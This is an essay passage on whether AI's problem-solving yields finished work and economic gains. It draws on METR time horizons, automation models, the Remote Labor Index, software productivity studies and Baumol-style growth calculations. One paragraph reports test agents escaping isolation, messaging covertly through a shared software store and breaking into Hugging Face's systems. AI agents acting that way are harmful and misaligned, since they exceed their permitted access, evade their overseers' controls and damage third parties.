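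METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. AI could therefore master one field after another even while improving in all of them at the same rate. Suppose the horizon in every field doubles every 3.6 months, but in one field it is a thousandth as long as in software. That field is then about ten doublings, or three years, behind software.

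AI may lag on tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Waves and tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* directly tests whether AI improves in sudden jumps on a few tasks or gradually on many. MIT researchers took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and gave examples of them to 41 language models. People experienced in the work then judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits.

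In a crashing wave, the success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, so a better model suddenly succeeds at tasks that were just out of reach. In a rising tide, the curve is nearly flat, and a better model does somewhat better at everything. The MIT curve was fairly flat. It implies that a model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of some length would succeed at about 53% of tasks ten times as long, compared with about 34% under the steeper slope that the researchers calculated from METR's data. Newer models improved by a similar amount on short and long tasks and, with few exceptions, across kinds of work. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in late 2025.

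The study also shows why doubling times need careful reading. The length of task a model could do at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's figure, yet success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. When success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small improvement greatly increases the length of task a model can do 60% of the time, so modest progress produces a very short doubling time. The researchers therefore prefer to quote success rates.

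They suspect that the two curves differ because METR's tasks are more deterministic, like finding a bug, whereas much office work has many acceptable answers. Conjectures are probably more like METR's tasks, since one wrong step can ruin a proof, while a slightly clumsy letter to a patient is still useful. So the same models could produce sudden breakthroughs in mathematics and gradual improvement at office work.

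The data end in 2025, and the researchers gave each model all the information it needed, which people seldom have in real work. They chose only tasks where a language model could plausibly save time, and left out purely physical work. Their evidence for a tide therefore covers much of a hospital's office work but little of its nursing.

### Why some problems come first

If abilities rise broadly, something other than a developer's choice has to explain why some problems are solved years before others. One explanation is that the answers to the problems solved first are easy to check, which makes reinforcement learning and repeated attempts more useful. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and notes that answers in both fields are easy to check.

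Software security fits the explanation well, because somebody who suspects a flaw can often demonstrate it by making the program fail. METR counted 39 disclosed flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by early August 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. But METR found that algorithms were not clearly improving any faster, though checking them is often just as easy. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and METR could attribute none of the gain to AI. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had contributed only a little.

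Easy checking is therefore not enough for a problem to be solved early. METR suggests that people may have spent more on finding flaws, that language models may be worse at some kinds of discovery, or that companies may be keeping their improvements secret. Secrecy is plausible for methods of training AI, which are worth a lot to a competitor, but much less so for a free chess program. Perhaps people had already found most of the easy improvements.

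Where nobody can check answers automatically, an AI has to learn from records of the work. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents an economic model of how such records accumulate. Each time a firm performs a task, it produces data that makes machines more productive at that task. Once machines are cheaper than workers, the firm automates the task, so workers help produce the data used to replace them. Firms tend to start with the tasks that have the most useful data.

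Whether the other tasks catch up depends on how easily more of one task makes up for less of another (the elasticity of substitution, σ) and how strongly additional data improves a machine (η). If σ is at most 1/η, machines eventually take over every task. When η is 0.5, for example, the threshold is σ = 2. Hospital patients need both scans and nursing, so a hospital has to keep providing a lot of nursing, and the data on nursing grow until machines can do it. If extra scans could replace nursing, the hospital would keep buying scans, collect even more data on them, and might never collect enough data on nursing to automate it.

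Data from one task can also help with another, as when a model that has learned to read X-rays learns more quickly to read other scans. If chains of such spillovers connect all tasks, Farboodi and colleagues show that machines eventually take over every task, whatever σ and η are. But this can take a long time, because machines may keep improving at a core of closely related, data-rich tasks while little useful data reaches the rest. In the basic version of the model, without spillovers or growing capital, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. If the exponent were one, a share of 20% after ten years would fall to 10% after twenty and 5% after forty.

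The model fits nursing better than mathematics. An AI that can check its own proofs can produce as much practice material as its developers will pay for, without waiting for mathematicians to do more work. When answers are easy to check, that partly makes up for a lack of data, so tasks that lack data and are hard to check are likely to be solved last.

### Moravec's paradox

Many such tasks are physical. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but had great difficulty matching a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The usual explanation is that evolution refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years but did not prepare people for tasks like algebra.

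*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay from early 2025, predicts that the tasks that suit human brains best will be the last ones AI masters. Multiplication suits them badly, and its steps are simple, so a cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. The gap is smaller in chess, because good players recognise patterns that are hard to reduce to rules.

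The paradox has a mixed record as a forecast. Recognising objects in photographs is the kind of skill it describes, yet computers became good at it once developers had millions of labelled pictures, which suggests that part of the difficulty was missing data. Robotics may be similar. Patel points out that people quickly learn to operate today's robots by remote control, which implies that the robots can already make many useful movements and that the harder part is teaching an AI to choose them. But a robot has to practise in real time or in an imperfect simulation, and it can break things. Nurses may therefore still have to turn patients who cannot move long after AI has learned to read those patients' scans.

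### What an answer is worth, and what it costs

The order in which AI has solved mathematical problems has had little to do with practical need. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he has no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas. AI companies also gain from solving famous problems because it shows what their models can do, and they would get less publicity for a slightly better way to schedule nurses. Many mathematicians object to this motive.

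Problems that cost little to solve hardly compete with each other for compute. OpenAI said its ten August solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, in a statement Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) read the figure as $2,000 for each problem, and complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how much it spent on failures. The cost of failures could matter more than this disagreement. If an attempt costs $200 and between 1% and 5% of attempts succeed, which was Understanding AI's guess at the time, then each solution costs $4,000 to $20,000 including failures, which is still less than a mathematician's salary for a few months.

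The hardest problems take much more compute. Navier–Stokes took 10,000 agents 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours. If an agent-hour cost about as much as an hour of ChatGPT Pro, which is only a guess, Navier–Stokes cost more than seventy times as much as the whole October batch. Somebody has to decide whether one famous theorem is worth that much, so people may well attempt the hardest problems one at a time, even while AI solves easier ones together.

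### Problems without a solving moment

Mathematical conjectures are unlike almost all the other problems people want solved. A proof settles a conjecture, and as djbinder points out, a theorem stays proven. Mathematicians may reach a proof in stages, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis in October and November, but they can say exactly what each stage established.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to spot sepsis earlier, and deaths fall from 30 in every 100 patients to 20, and later to 15. There is no obvious point at which the AI has solved sepsis. Deaths can rise again if bacteria become resistant to the drugs. Even a complete cure would have to pass trials and reach patients. Smallpox was solved at a clear point, when the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980 after a long vaccination campaign, but few diseases can disappear so completely.

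Poverty fits premise 3 even less well. A government can choose an income line and count the people below it, but a family that rises above the line this year can fall back next year. Richer countries also tend to draw the line higher. Illness keeps people from working, and lack of money keeps them from getting treatment, so progress on one problem depends on progress on the other. An AI might help with both at once, but nobody could finish solving one before starting on the other.

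## Do solved tasks add up to finished work?

The integration objection to premise 4 (that solved problems add up to large gains for people) is that most work consists of linked tasks, so an AI could succeed at nearly all of them without finishing the work. For example, if a hospital chooses the right drug for a patient with sepsis but gives it too late, the drug may not help.

The simplest version of the objection is that the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. If a piece of work has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the result, then the whole succeeds with probability pⁿ. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a ten-step project correctly only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

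But the same rule applies to people. If nurses, laboratory staff and doctors also succeed at each step 95% of the time, they too finish only 60% of the work properly, and an AI that matches them at every step matches them overall. The objection therefore holds only if people are better at what happens between the steps. For example, a pharmacist who sees an odd dose rings the ward. If people catch and fix half of their errors, their success rate rises from 95% to 97.5% per step and from 60% to 78% overall. An AI that made the same errors but never noticed them would remain at 60%.

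In the 2023 survey, AI researchers expected a 69-year gap between machines doing every task and machines doing all labour. The multiplication rule explains little of that gap. If a job has 100 steps and an AI succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it completes the whole job 37% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the AI has to cut its failure rate per step from 1% to about 0.1%. If that rate halved every year, the improvement would take a little over three years.

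### When a machine takes over part of a job

In 1986, a single faulty seal, called an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after it, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one task done badly spoils the rest. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) asked in *O-Ring Automation* what happens when a machine takes over some of the tasks in such a job.

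In a simple version, the quality of a task equals the hours a worker spends on it, and output is the product of the qualities. A worker with two hours for two tasks spends one on each, so output is 1 × 1 = 1. Then a machine takes over one task at a quality of 0.6, below the worker's 1. The worker now spends both hours on the other task, which raises its quality to 2 and output to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

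Partial automation can add to finished work well before AI matches the worker's quality, because the worker can spend the saved time on the remaining tasks. If a job has n equal tasks and a machine takes over k of them, output rises when the machine's quality, as a fraction of the worker's earlier quality, is above ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k). The more tasks the machine takes over, the closer it has to come to the worker's quality. To break even, a machine that takes over one task in ten has to be only 39% as good as the worker was, and one that takes over nine has to be 77% as good. One that takes over all ten has to be fully as good, because the worker has no tasks left to spend the saved time on.

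The example also shows why adding up gains task by task gives the wrong answer. Once the first machine is in place, the worker does the second task at a quality of 2. Giving that task to another machine of quality 0.6 would cut output from 1.2 to 0.36. The firm might still do it to save on wages, but it saves the worker's whole wage only when no task is left. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, describes a $10 million investment that automates one task. If the job has 19 other tasks, the firm still needs the worker, but if this is the last one, it doesn't. So firms may automate several tasks at once even when machines improve gradually. One reader of the essay concluded that such workers become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

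The assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality is generous. A nurse who has checked a dose twice gains little by checking it again. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the machine in the example lowers output to about 0.85 and would need a quality of 0.71 to break even.

Automation can also take away useful practice. *Workflows and Automation* models work in which doing one task makes people better at related ones. A radiologist who stops reading easy scans, for example, may get worse at difficult ones. People in such jobs keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, to stay in practice, so automating the first few tasks adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest adds more, because people no longer need the practice.

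### One check for several steps

In practice, somebody often checks the result and asks for another attempt, so a failure doesn't always ruin the result as it does in the multiplication rule. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm whose work is a fixed sequence of necessary steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or give it to an AI and check the output. The worker can also let the AI do several steps in a row, called a chain, and check only the last one. If the check fails, the AI tries the whole chain again.

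Suppose an AI collects a patient's records, summarises them and drafts a letter to the family doctor. It succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and checking either a single step or the finished letter takes ten minutes. All three steps succeed 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so a worker who checks only the finished letter spends an average of 10/0.729, or about 14 minutes, on checking before getting a good one. Checking each step separately takes 3 × 10/0.9, or about 33 minutes. The AI fails more often over the whole chain than at any single step, but checking only the finished letter still takes hospital staff less than half as long.

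For the same reason, a firm may give AI a step that people do better. In one example by Demirer and colleagues, taking the units as minutes, the first of three steps takes a person 25 minutes, and the AI succeeds at it 95% of the time. The second takes a person 6 minutes, and the AI's success rate is 30%. The third takes a person 8 minutes, while checking the AI's version takes 4, and the AI's success rate is 90%. If the firm assigns each step separately to whichever takes less time, the person does the first two and the total is 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three, the total is 15.6 minutes. Although the AI is bad at the middle step, giving that step to a person would break the chain and leave the 25-minute first step to be done by hand as well.

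The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues describe a process with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, the AI can chain them, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. Two hospitals with the same tasks in a different order could therefore benefit differently from the same AI.

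Chaining can also turn smooth progress into a sudden change. Suppose a job has ten steps that take a person four minutes each, and a check takes ten minutes however many steps it covers. The cheapest arrangement then depends on how reliable the AI is:

| AI's success per step | Steps given to AI | Worker's time |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | none | 40 minutes |
| 87% | eight | 38.5 minutes |
| 90% | all ten | 28.7 minutes |
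| 95% | all ten | 16.7 minutes |
| 99% | all ten | 11.1 minutes |

Improving the AI's success rate from 50% to 86% has no effect on this job, but at 87% the AI takes over most of it from the worker. At 95%, the AI still fails in four attempts out of ten, as the multiplication rule predicts, but using it cuts the worker's time by more than half.

This answers the multiplication rule well when checks are quick and failed attempts do no harm. A hospital can't take back an injection the way it can redraft a letter. The model also assumes that checks never miss an error. Checking a letter based on a hundred pages of records may take longer if nobody has looked at the summary first.

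Demirer and colleagues tested the model by combining ratings of which tasks AI can do with records of how people used Anthropic's models. They took the order of steps from descriptions of business processes by people who carry them out, and had a language model order the tasks for a wider range of occupations. They found that steps done by AI occur next to each other more often than they would by chance. When similar steps appear in different workflows, AI is more likely to do the ones whose neighbouring steps it also does. People also do more of the work in workflows where the steps suited to AI are scattered, even when the share of such steps is the same. These patterns fit the theory well, but they could have a different cause from the one it proposes. Neighbouring steps may use the same software, for instance, and a worker who opens an AI tool for one of them may keep using it.

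### Jobs that are hard to take apart

Chaining happens within a job, but employers also have to decide which tasks belong in a job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes job boundaries as a compromise between the gains from dividing work more finely and the effort of putting the pieces back together. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) calls a job a weak bundle if a firm can separate its tasks cheaply. AI can then take over one task and leave the worker a narrower job. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks costs too much, so AI helps the worker with a task but doesn't take it over.

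In *The task is not the job*, Garicano contrasts bookkeeping clerks with accountants. Clerks record transactions, a task that is easy to separate from other work. An accountant works out how tax law applies to a client, signs the audit and answers for it in court, and these tasks are hard to separate from one another.

A job's tasks can form a strong bundle, meaning they are hard to split between AI and people, because nobody can predict which ones a customer will need. For two years, a customer service firm in Hangzhou has used an AI model built for its field, but it keeps its human agents because a routine call can suddenly become delicate, and constantly switching between AI and people would cost too much. Doing one task can also help with another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. It may also be hard to tell who caused a mistake when tasks are split,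 for example when an AI drafts a document and a person signs it, and banks and regulators want somebody to hold responsible.

Most of this protects people only from an AI that can do part of the job. If talking to the patient improves the reading of a scan, an AI that does both gets the same benefit. An AI that can handle delicate calls doesn't have to pass them on. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Garicano, describes an "autonomy threshold", the level of ability at which AI can do the work alone. Cruise control is below it and a self-driving car is above it. Messier jobs have higher thresholds, but an AI that matched people at every task, including dealing with patients and surgeons, should be above the threshold in most jobs. Legal responsibility is different because it depends on courts and regulators as well as ability.

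AI can even change how work is divided into jobs without automating any of it. A worker who takes over from another has to reconstruct what the other knew. In the model in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), this effort is one reason to keep several tasks in one job. If AI gave each doctor a reliable account of what the previous one had found, a hospital might divide the work differently, even though doctors would still do all of it.

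When AI takes over a task, someone has to reorganise the remaining work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers a hospital whose radiologists no longer read most images. The hospital could combine advising other doctors and supervising the AI model in one job, or split them between two specialists. Until it decides, it may treat patients no faster, even if the AI reads scans very well.

### Many AIs working together

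Large projects are too much for one worker, and may be too much for one AI agent. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) distinguish two abilities that a firm needs. Competence is how well its members do their tasks. Coordination is how well they work together, which determines how large the firm can usefully become. An AI can surpass people in only one of these abilities.

In their example, six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers have the opposite scores. The firm needs both skills, and its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores, 2/(1/y₁ + 1/y₂), which is low if either average is low. A coder or writer alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would be more competent than any one person but less competent than the team. But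 if it matched the specialists at each skill, as premise 1 requires, it would score 9 at both and the team would lose its advantage. People would then have to rely on being better at coordination.

For coordination, Imas and colleagues use a score y. Output per member is highest in a firm of size

m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1.

At y = 0.75, the score of the coders and writers, the best size is six. At 0.97 it is about 57, and at 0.99 it is 174. From y = 1 upwards there is no best size, because each additional member makes the others more productive. Making an AI more competent raises the output of every firm that uses it but doesn't change the best size. Imas and colleagues admit that this formula is somewhat ad hoc, and they don't offer their scenarios as forecasts. The useful part is the threshold at y = 1. If AIs reach it, a single AI firm could supply a large market, but below it even highly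 competent AIs hinder each other in large firms.

There are good reasons to think AIs could become better at this than people. Copies of one model share the same weights, can pass on everything they have worked out instead of a short summary, and don't compete for promotion. But copies also tend to have the same blind spots, so one may be a poor judge of another's work.

So far, AI agents coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks because they misunderstood each other, lost information or checked their work badly. In another test, adding agents worsened performance on sequential planning by 39% to 70%. Those models are now old, but the problem remains. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. In training, the agents easily settle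 into working independently. So the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem may have been making thousands of separate attempts more than collaborating like a large research institute.

One security incident suggests that agents can already organise themselves. In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of software. They turned it into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination, because the agents acted on false beliefs about how the tests were scored and didn't carry out their assigned tasks. But it also shows that developers need to get agents to cooperate on the right thing, as well as make them able to cooperate.

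### Whole projects

The most direct way to find out whether AI can finish work is to give it complete projects. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had done, mostly for clients on the platform Upwork. They included architectural designs, animations, games and data analyses. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few had cost more than $10,000. An AI agent received the client's instructions and files. People then compared its result with the freelancer's and counted it as a success if a reasonable client would have accepted it as at least as good.

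In October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. Models were already close to professionals at many shorter tasks, so the result strongly supported the integration objection. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while the older Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

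The multiplication rule helps explain such a jump. If each project had ten equally difficult steps, the AI's success rate at each step would be 69% for a score of 2.5% and 92% for a score of 41.3%. Halving the remaining failure rate at each step would raise the score to about 65%. Much of the improvement could therefore come from ordinary progress on individual steps, without any special progress at connecting them. The index can't separate these two kinds of progress. Either way, it is hard to argue that success at tasks doesn't lead to finished projects.

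However, the projects leave out much of the integration that jobs require. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involved physical work or talking to the client, and made sure the instructions contained everything the AI needed. A freelancer often spends the first day finding out what the client wants. A client who uses the AI also has to work out which of its results are good, whereas trained people did that for the index.

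### More code, fewer releases

Software development is an example of AI speeding up one part of a longer process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who used AI with similar ones who didn't. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The total increase was 140% with agents that work alongside a developer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

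Much less of this extra coding reached users. According to MIT Sloan, developers produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As a rough illustration, suppose coding and human work combine in the standard formula with this elasticity, weighted so that 180% more coding yields 30% more releases. Unlimited coding would then yield only about 33% more releases than before.

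The finding is strong evidence that writing code was not the only constraint on software. People also have to decide what to build, test it, fit it into existing systems and persuade others to use it. But releases are an imperfect measure of finished work. A nurse might build a small program to plan the ward's shifts and never publish it, and a developer might put more improvements into each release. Total app use also depends on how much time people want to spend on their phones.

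*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.5 million public commits credited to AI in September 2026, almost twenty times as many as a year earlier. It notes that such counts don't show how much more usable software people got.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they each got accepted per month. The company paid for as much AI as they wanted to use.

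Developers' output hardly changed when the order came. It rose by about 12% when a developer began to use AI, kept rising with experience, and was nearly double in the tenth month. The gain didn't come just from splitting the same work into smaller pieces, since the additional pull requests were larger and contained more new features and fixes. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of it. The share of changes that the company reversed didn't rise, so quality doesn't seem to have collapsed.

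Checking came under strain because each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. This is the weak point of relying on quick checks in the chaining model. AI makes work easier to produce, but people still have limited attention for checking it, and a check meant to take ten minutes can become a click. The rate of reversals stayed flat, which suggests that this had done little visible damage by April 2026, though some software faults take years to appear.

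He and colleagues also found that the gain was concentrated in newer parts of the company's software and almost absent in the oldest. The company had unusually good conditions for AI, but even there, work was harder to speed up when it had to fit into a system people had been building since 2012.

### Could AI learn to connect the tasks?

Integration is itself a task, which people do at work when they plan a project, tell a colleague what matters or notice that two reports contradict each other. An AI with parity at every task would therefore be as good at integration as people are. This is a correct reply to the integration objection, but it makes premise 1 harder to satisfy. An AI that could read scans, choose drugs and write letters as well as any doctor but couldn't run the ward would not have parity.

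AI seems to be learning this kind of work. The rise in the Remote Labor Index is one sign. METR's time horizons are another, since a task that takes a skilled person 27 hours involves many decisions about what to do next. An AI can also avoid some integration, since one system that knew every medical specialty would have fewer colleagues to brief.

But training an AI to combine tasks into finished work is harder than training it to do isolated tasks. When a project with a hundred steps fails, the result alone doesn't show which step went wrong. The result can also be difficult to judge. Mazeika and colleagues had to use human judges because the AI judges of 2025 couldn't evaluate such varied work. And an AI that can't learn on the job would need somebody to write down what is particular to each workplace, such as how the biologist in Patel's story prepares her slides.

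Some connecting work also depends on authority. Garicano gives the example of an electrician and a plumber who both need the same wall on the same day, a conflict their contracts don't cover. A manager decides who goes first, and can be fired if the decision turns out badly. An AI might decide just as sensibly, but nobody can sue it or fire it. Garicano thinks AI could in principle acquire this kind of standing, but points out that the courts, registers and licences behind human managers took centuries to develop.

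AI may not need such standing. Companies are already responsible for what their machines do, so a manager could remain responsible while an AI made most of the decisions. One person could then oversee far more building sites or hospital wards than now. But a manager who has to approve hundreds of decisions a day may end up approving them without comment, like the reviewers in the software company.

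## How far do the tasks left to people limit the gains?

An AI might do some jobs perfectly and others not at all. It could read every scan, write every letter and plan every shift at almost no cost, while people still turned patients, wired buildings and looked after small children. Many economists think people would then end up much less rich than technologists expect, because the work left to people would limit the gains from the rest. If they are right, premise 4 (that solved problems add up to large gains for people) could be false for a long time, even if the AI never made a mistake at its own tasks.

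### Baumol's cost disease

If a hospital spends $100 per patient on scans and $100 on nursing, and AI cuts the cost of scans to $10, the total falls from $200 to $110, a saving of 45%. A second tenfold cut, to $1, lowers the total to $101, a saving of only 8%, because nursing already made up 91% of the $110 bill. After that, making scans cheaper can save at most $1 more.

The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967. Industries that quickly become more productive, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, including many services, grow. When other employers become more productive and raise wages, the hospital also has to pay its nurses more to keep them, even if each nurse cares for no more patients than before. Because costs rise in this way, economists call the pattern a cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones write in *Artificial Intelligence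 and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Baumol's idea helps explain why two centuries of automation haven't made growth accelerate. In Joseph Zeira's simple 1998 model, machines do a share α of the work, and output per worker grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the rate of general technical progress. If g is 1%, raising the machines' share from a third to a half raises growth from 1.5% to 2%. Automation should therefore have raised both growth and the share of income that goes to owners of machines, but both were roughly constant for most of the twentieth century. In Zeira's model, plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When Aghion and colleagues drop that assumption, each newly automated task raises the owners' share of income, each fall in the cost of machine work lowers it, and the two effects can cancel out.

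### Ten tasks, one at a time

Jones, whose essay on weak links came up earlier, has since worked out the numbers with a colleague at Stanford. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe the economy with a standard production function:

Y = (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + … + aₙYₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task done, and a₁ to aₙ are weights for how much each task matters. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one task makes up for another. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term shrinks toward zero as people or machines do more of that task. Even if machines do an unlimited amount of one task, the terms for the other tasks keep total output finite.

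In a competitive economy, a task's share of total cost equals its term's share of the sum in brackets. If AI makes tasks with a combined cost share of s infinitely productive, the sum therefore shrinks to 1 − s of its earlier size, and output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Suppose the economy consists of ten tasks with equal cost shares, σ is 0.3, and AI makes one task after another infinitely productive. After the first task, s is 0.1 and output is only 1.05 times its starting level. Output reaches 1.35 times its starting level after five tasks and 2.7 times after nine, and it becomes unlimited after the tenth.

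This calculation leaves out the workers whose tasks the AI has taken over. It keeps the amount of work on the remaining tasks constant, as if everyone else had gone home. In an economy that began with labour alone, those workers could move to the tasks that still need people. After five tasks, each remaining one would have twice as many workers as before, and after nine the last one would have ten times as many. Output would therefore be larger by a further factor of 1/(1 − s), which gives

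(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)).

| Tasks AI has taken over | Output if freed workers stop working | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 10 | unlimited | unlimited |

The real gain would probably be somewhere between the two columns. Radiologists can't become good nurses in a week, and some would never want to. The right-hand column also assumes that labour was the only cost, but part of the cost of any task today is for buildings and machines, which are often harder to move than people.

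In both columns, later tasks add much more than earlier ones. If AI took over one task every five years and the freed workers stopped working, growth would average 0.9% a year during the first five years and about 6% a year while AI took over the ninth task. Solving problems one at a time would therefore bring small economic gains at first, even if each solution were perfect. Anyone who judged AI's economic value by its first few successes would badly underestimate how much the last few could add.

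### Free software and free office work

Jones and Tonetti apply the first formula to the American economy. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. With σ at 0.3, unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1%, and with σ at 0.5, by about 2%.

Jones and Tonetti then consider all cognitive work, or anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. They calculate that making that third of the economy infinitely productive would raise GDP by only 18%. With less rounding, the figure is 19%.

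Spread over ten years, a gain of 19% would nearly double American growth, adding about 1.8 percentage points a year to a rate that has averaged about 2% for 150 years. That figure assumes that the office workers all stop working. If they moved into physical work and did it as well as the people already there, the number of workers on those tasks would double, and the same production function gives a gain of about 48% without any additional machines. Retraining half the workforce as electricians and nurses would take a long time, but it is one way to produce more of everything else once AI does the office work.

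### How well does anyone know σ?

These results depend heavily on σ, and small changes in it matter a great deal:

| σ | Unlimited software (2% of costs) | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of costs) | Nine tasks out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 1,000 |

The figures are output as a multiple of its starting level, with freed workers staying out of work.

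Economists have never measured σ for the tasks of a whole economy, but they have estimated a related quantity, how easily firms replace labour with capital. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies with a final estimate of 0.3, and two other papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ, because the estimates may also include firms switching tasks from workers to machines, which makes substitution between tasks look easier than it is.

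The value of σ is still unsettled enough that Jones and Tonetti changed it within months. Their January draft used 0.5, so unlimited cognitive work raised GDP by 50%. The March version uses 0.3. Jones's published essay, as Conversable Economist (2026) describes it, has AI replacing half of all economic inputs for a gain of 19%, which fits a σ of about 0.2. The expected gain fell by more than half without any new discovery about AI.

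The best evidence that σ is below 1 comes from computers. A computer chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that pays for computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. But this mostly shows what happens when computers get better at what they already do. AI gives them new things to do, which could raise their share again. The figures come from a December 2024 data release, so they also miss most of the recent AI spending.

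There is no strong reason to expect σ to stay fixed. Economists estimate it from ordinary changes in wages and prices, but the formula applies those estimates to work that costs nothing. Given enough time, people find ways around a scarce task. A builder who can't find electricians might buy walls that were wired in a factory. An AI that is good at engineering could find many more of these alternatives, which would make tasks easier to replace and raise σ.

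But substitution could also get harder as some things become abundant. The first free film a person watches in an evening may be a good substitute for going out to dinner, but the fifth probably isn't. Conversable Economist similarly points out that unlimited entertainment creates no additional land or natural resources. So a single value of σ is a convenient simplification, and it is least reliable for the extreme changes that people most want to know about.

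### What past automation was worth

The same theory implies that automation has been extremely valuable so far. To measure its value, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. No statistical office records that, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate it. For each industry, the AI listed 100 or more essential tasks and estimated how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. According to these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

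People's share of the tasks therefore fell from 67% to 19%. By the second formula, with σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks would have multiplied output per worker by about six. Jones and Tonetti's measure of labour productivity, which adjusts for labour's share of income, rose about 5.4-fold over the period. Concentration alone would account for that whole rise, with no gain from people getting better at the tasks themselves.

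This is consistent with people being much better educated now, because the official statistics that Jones and Tonetti start from already subtract the effect of education. They also suspect that a college graduate today would not be much better than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer.

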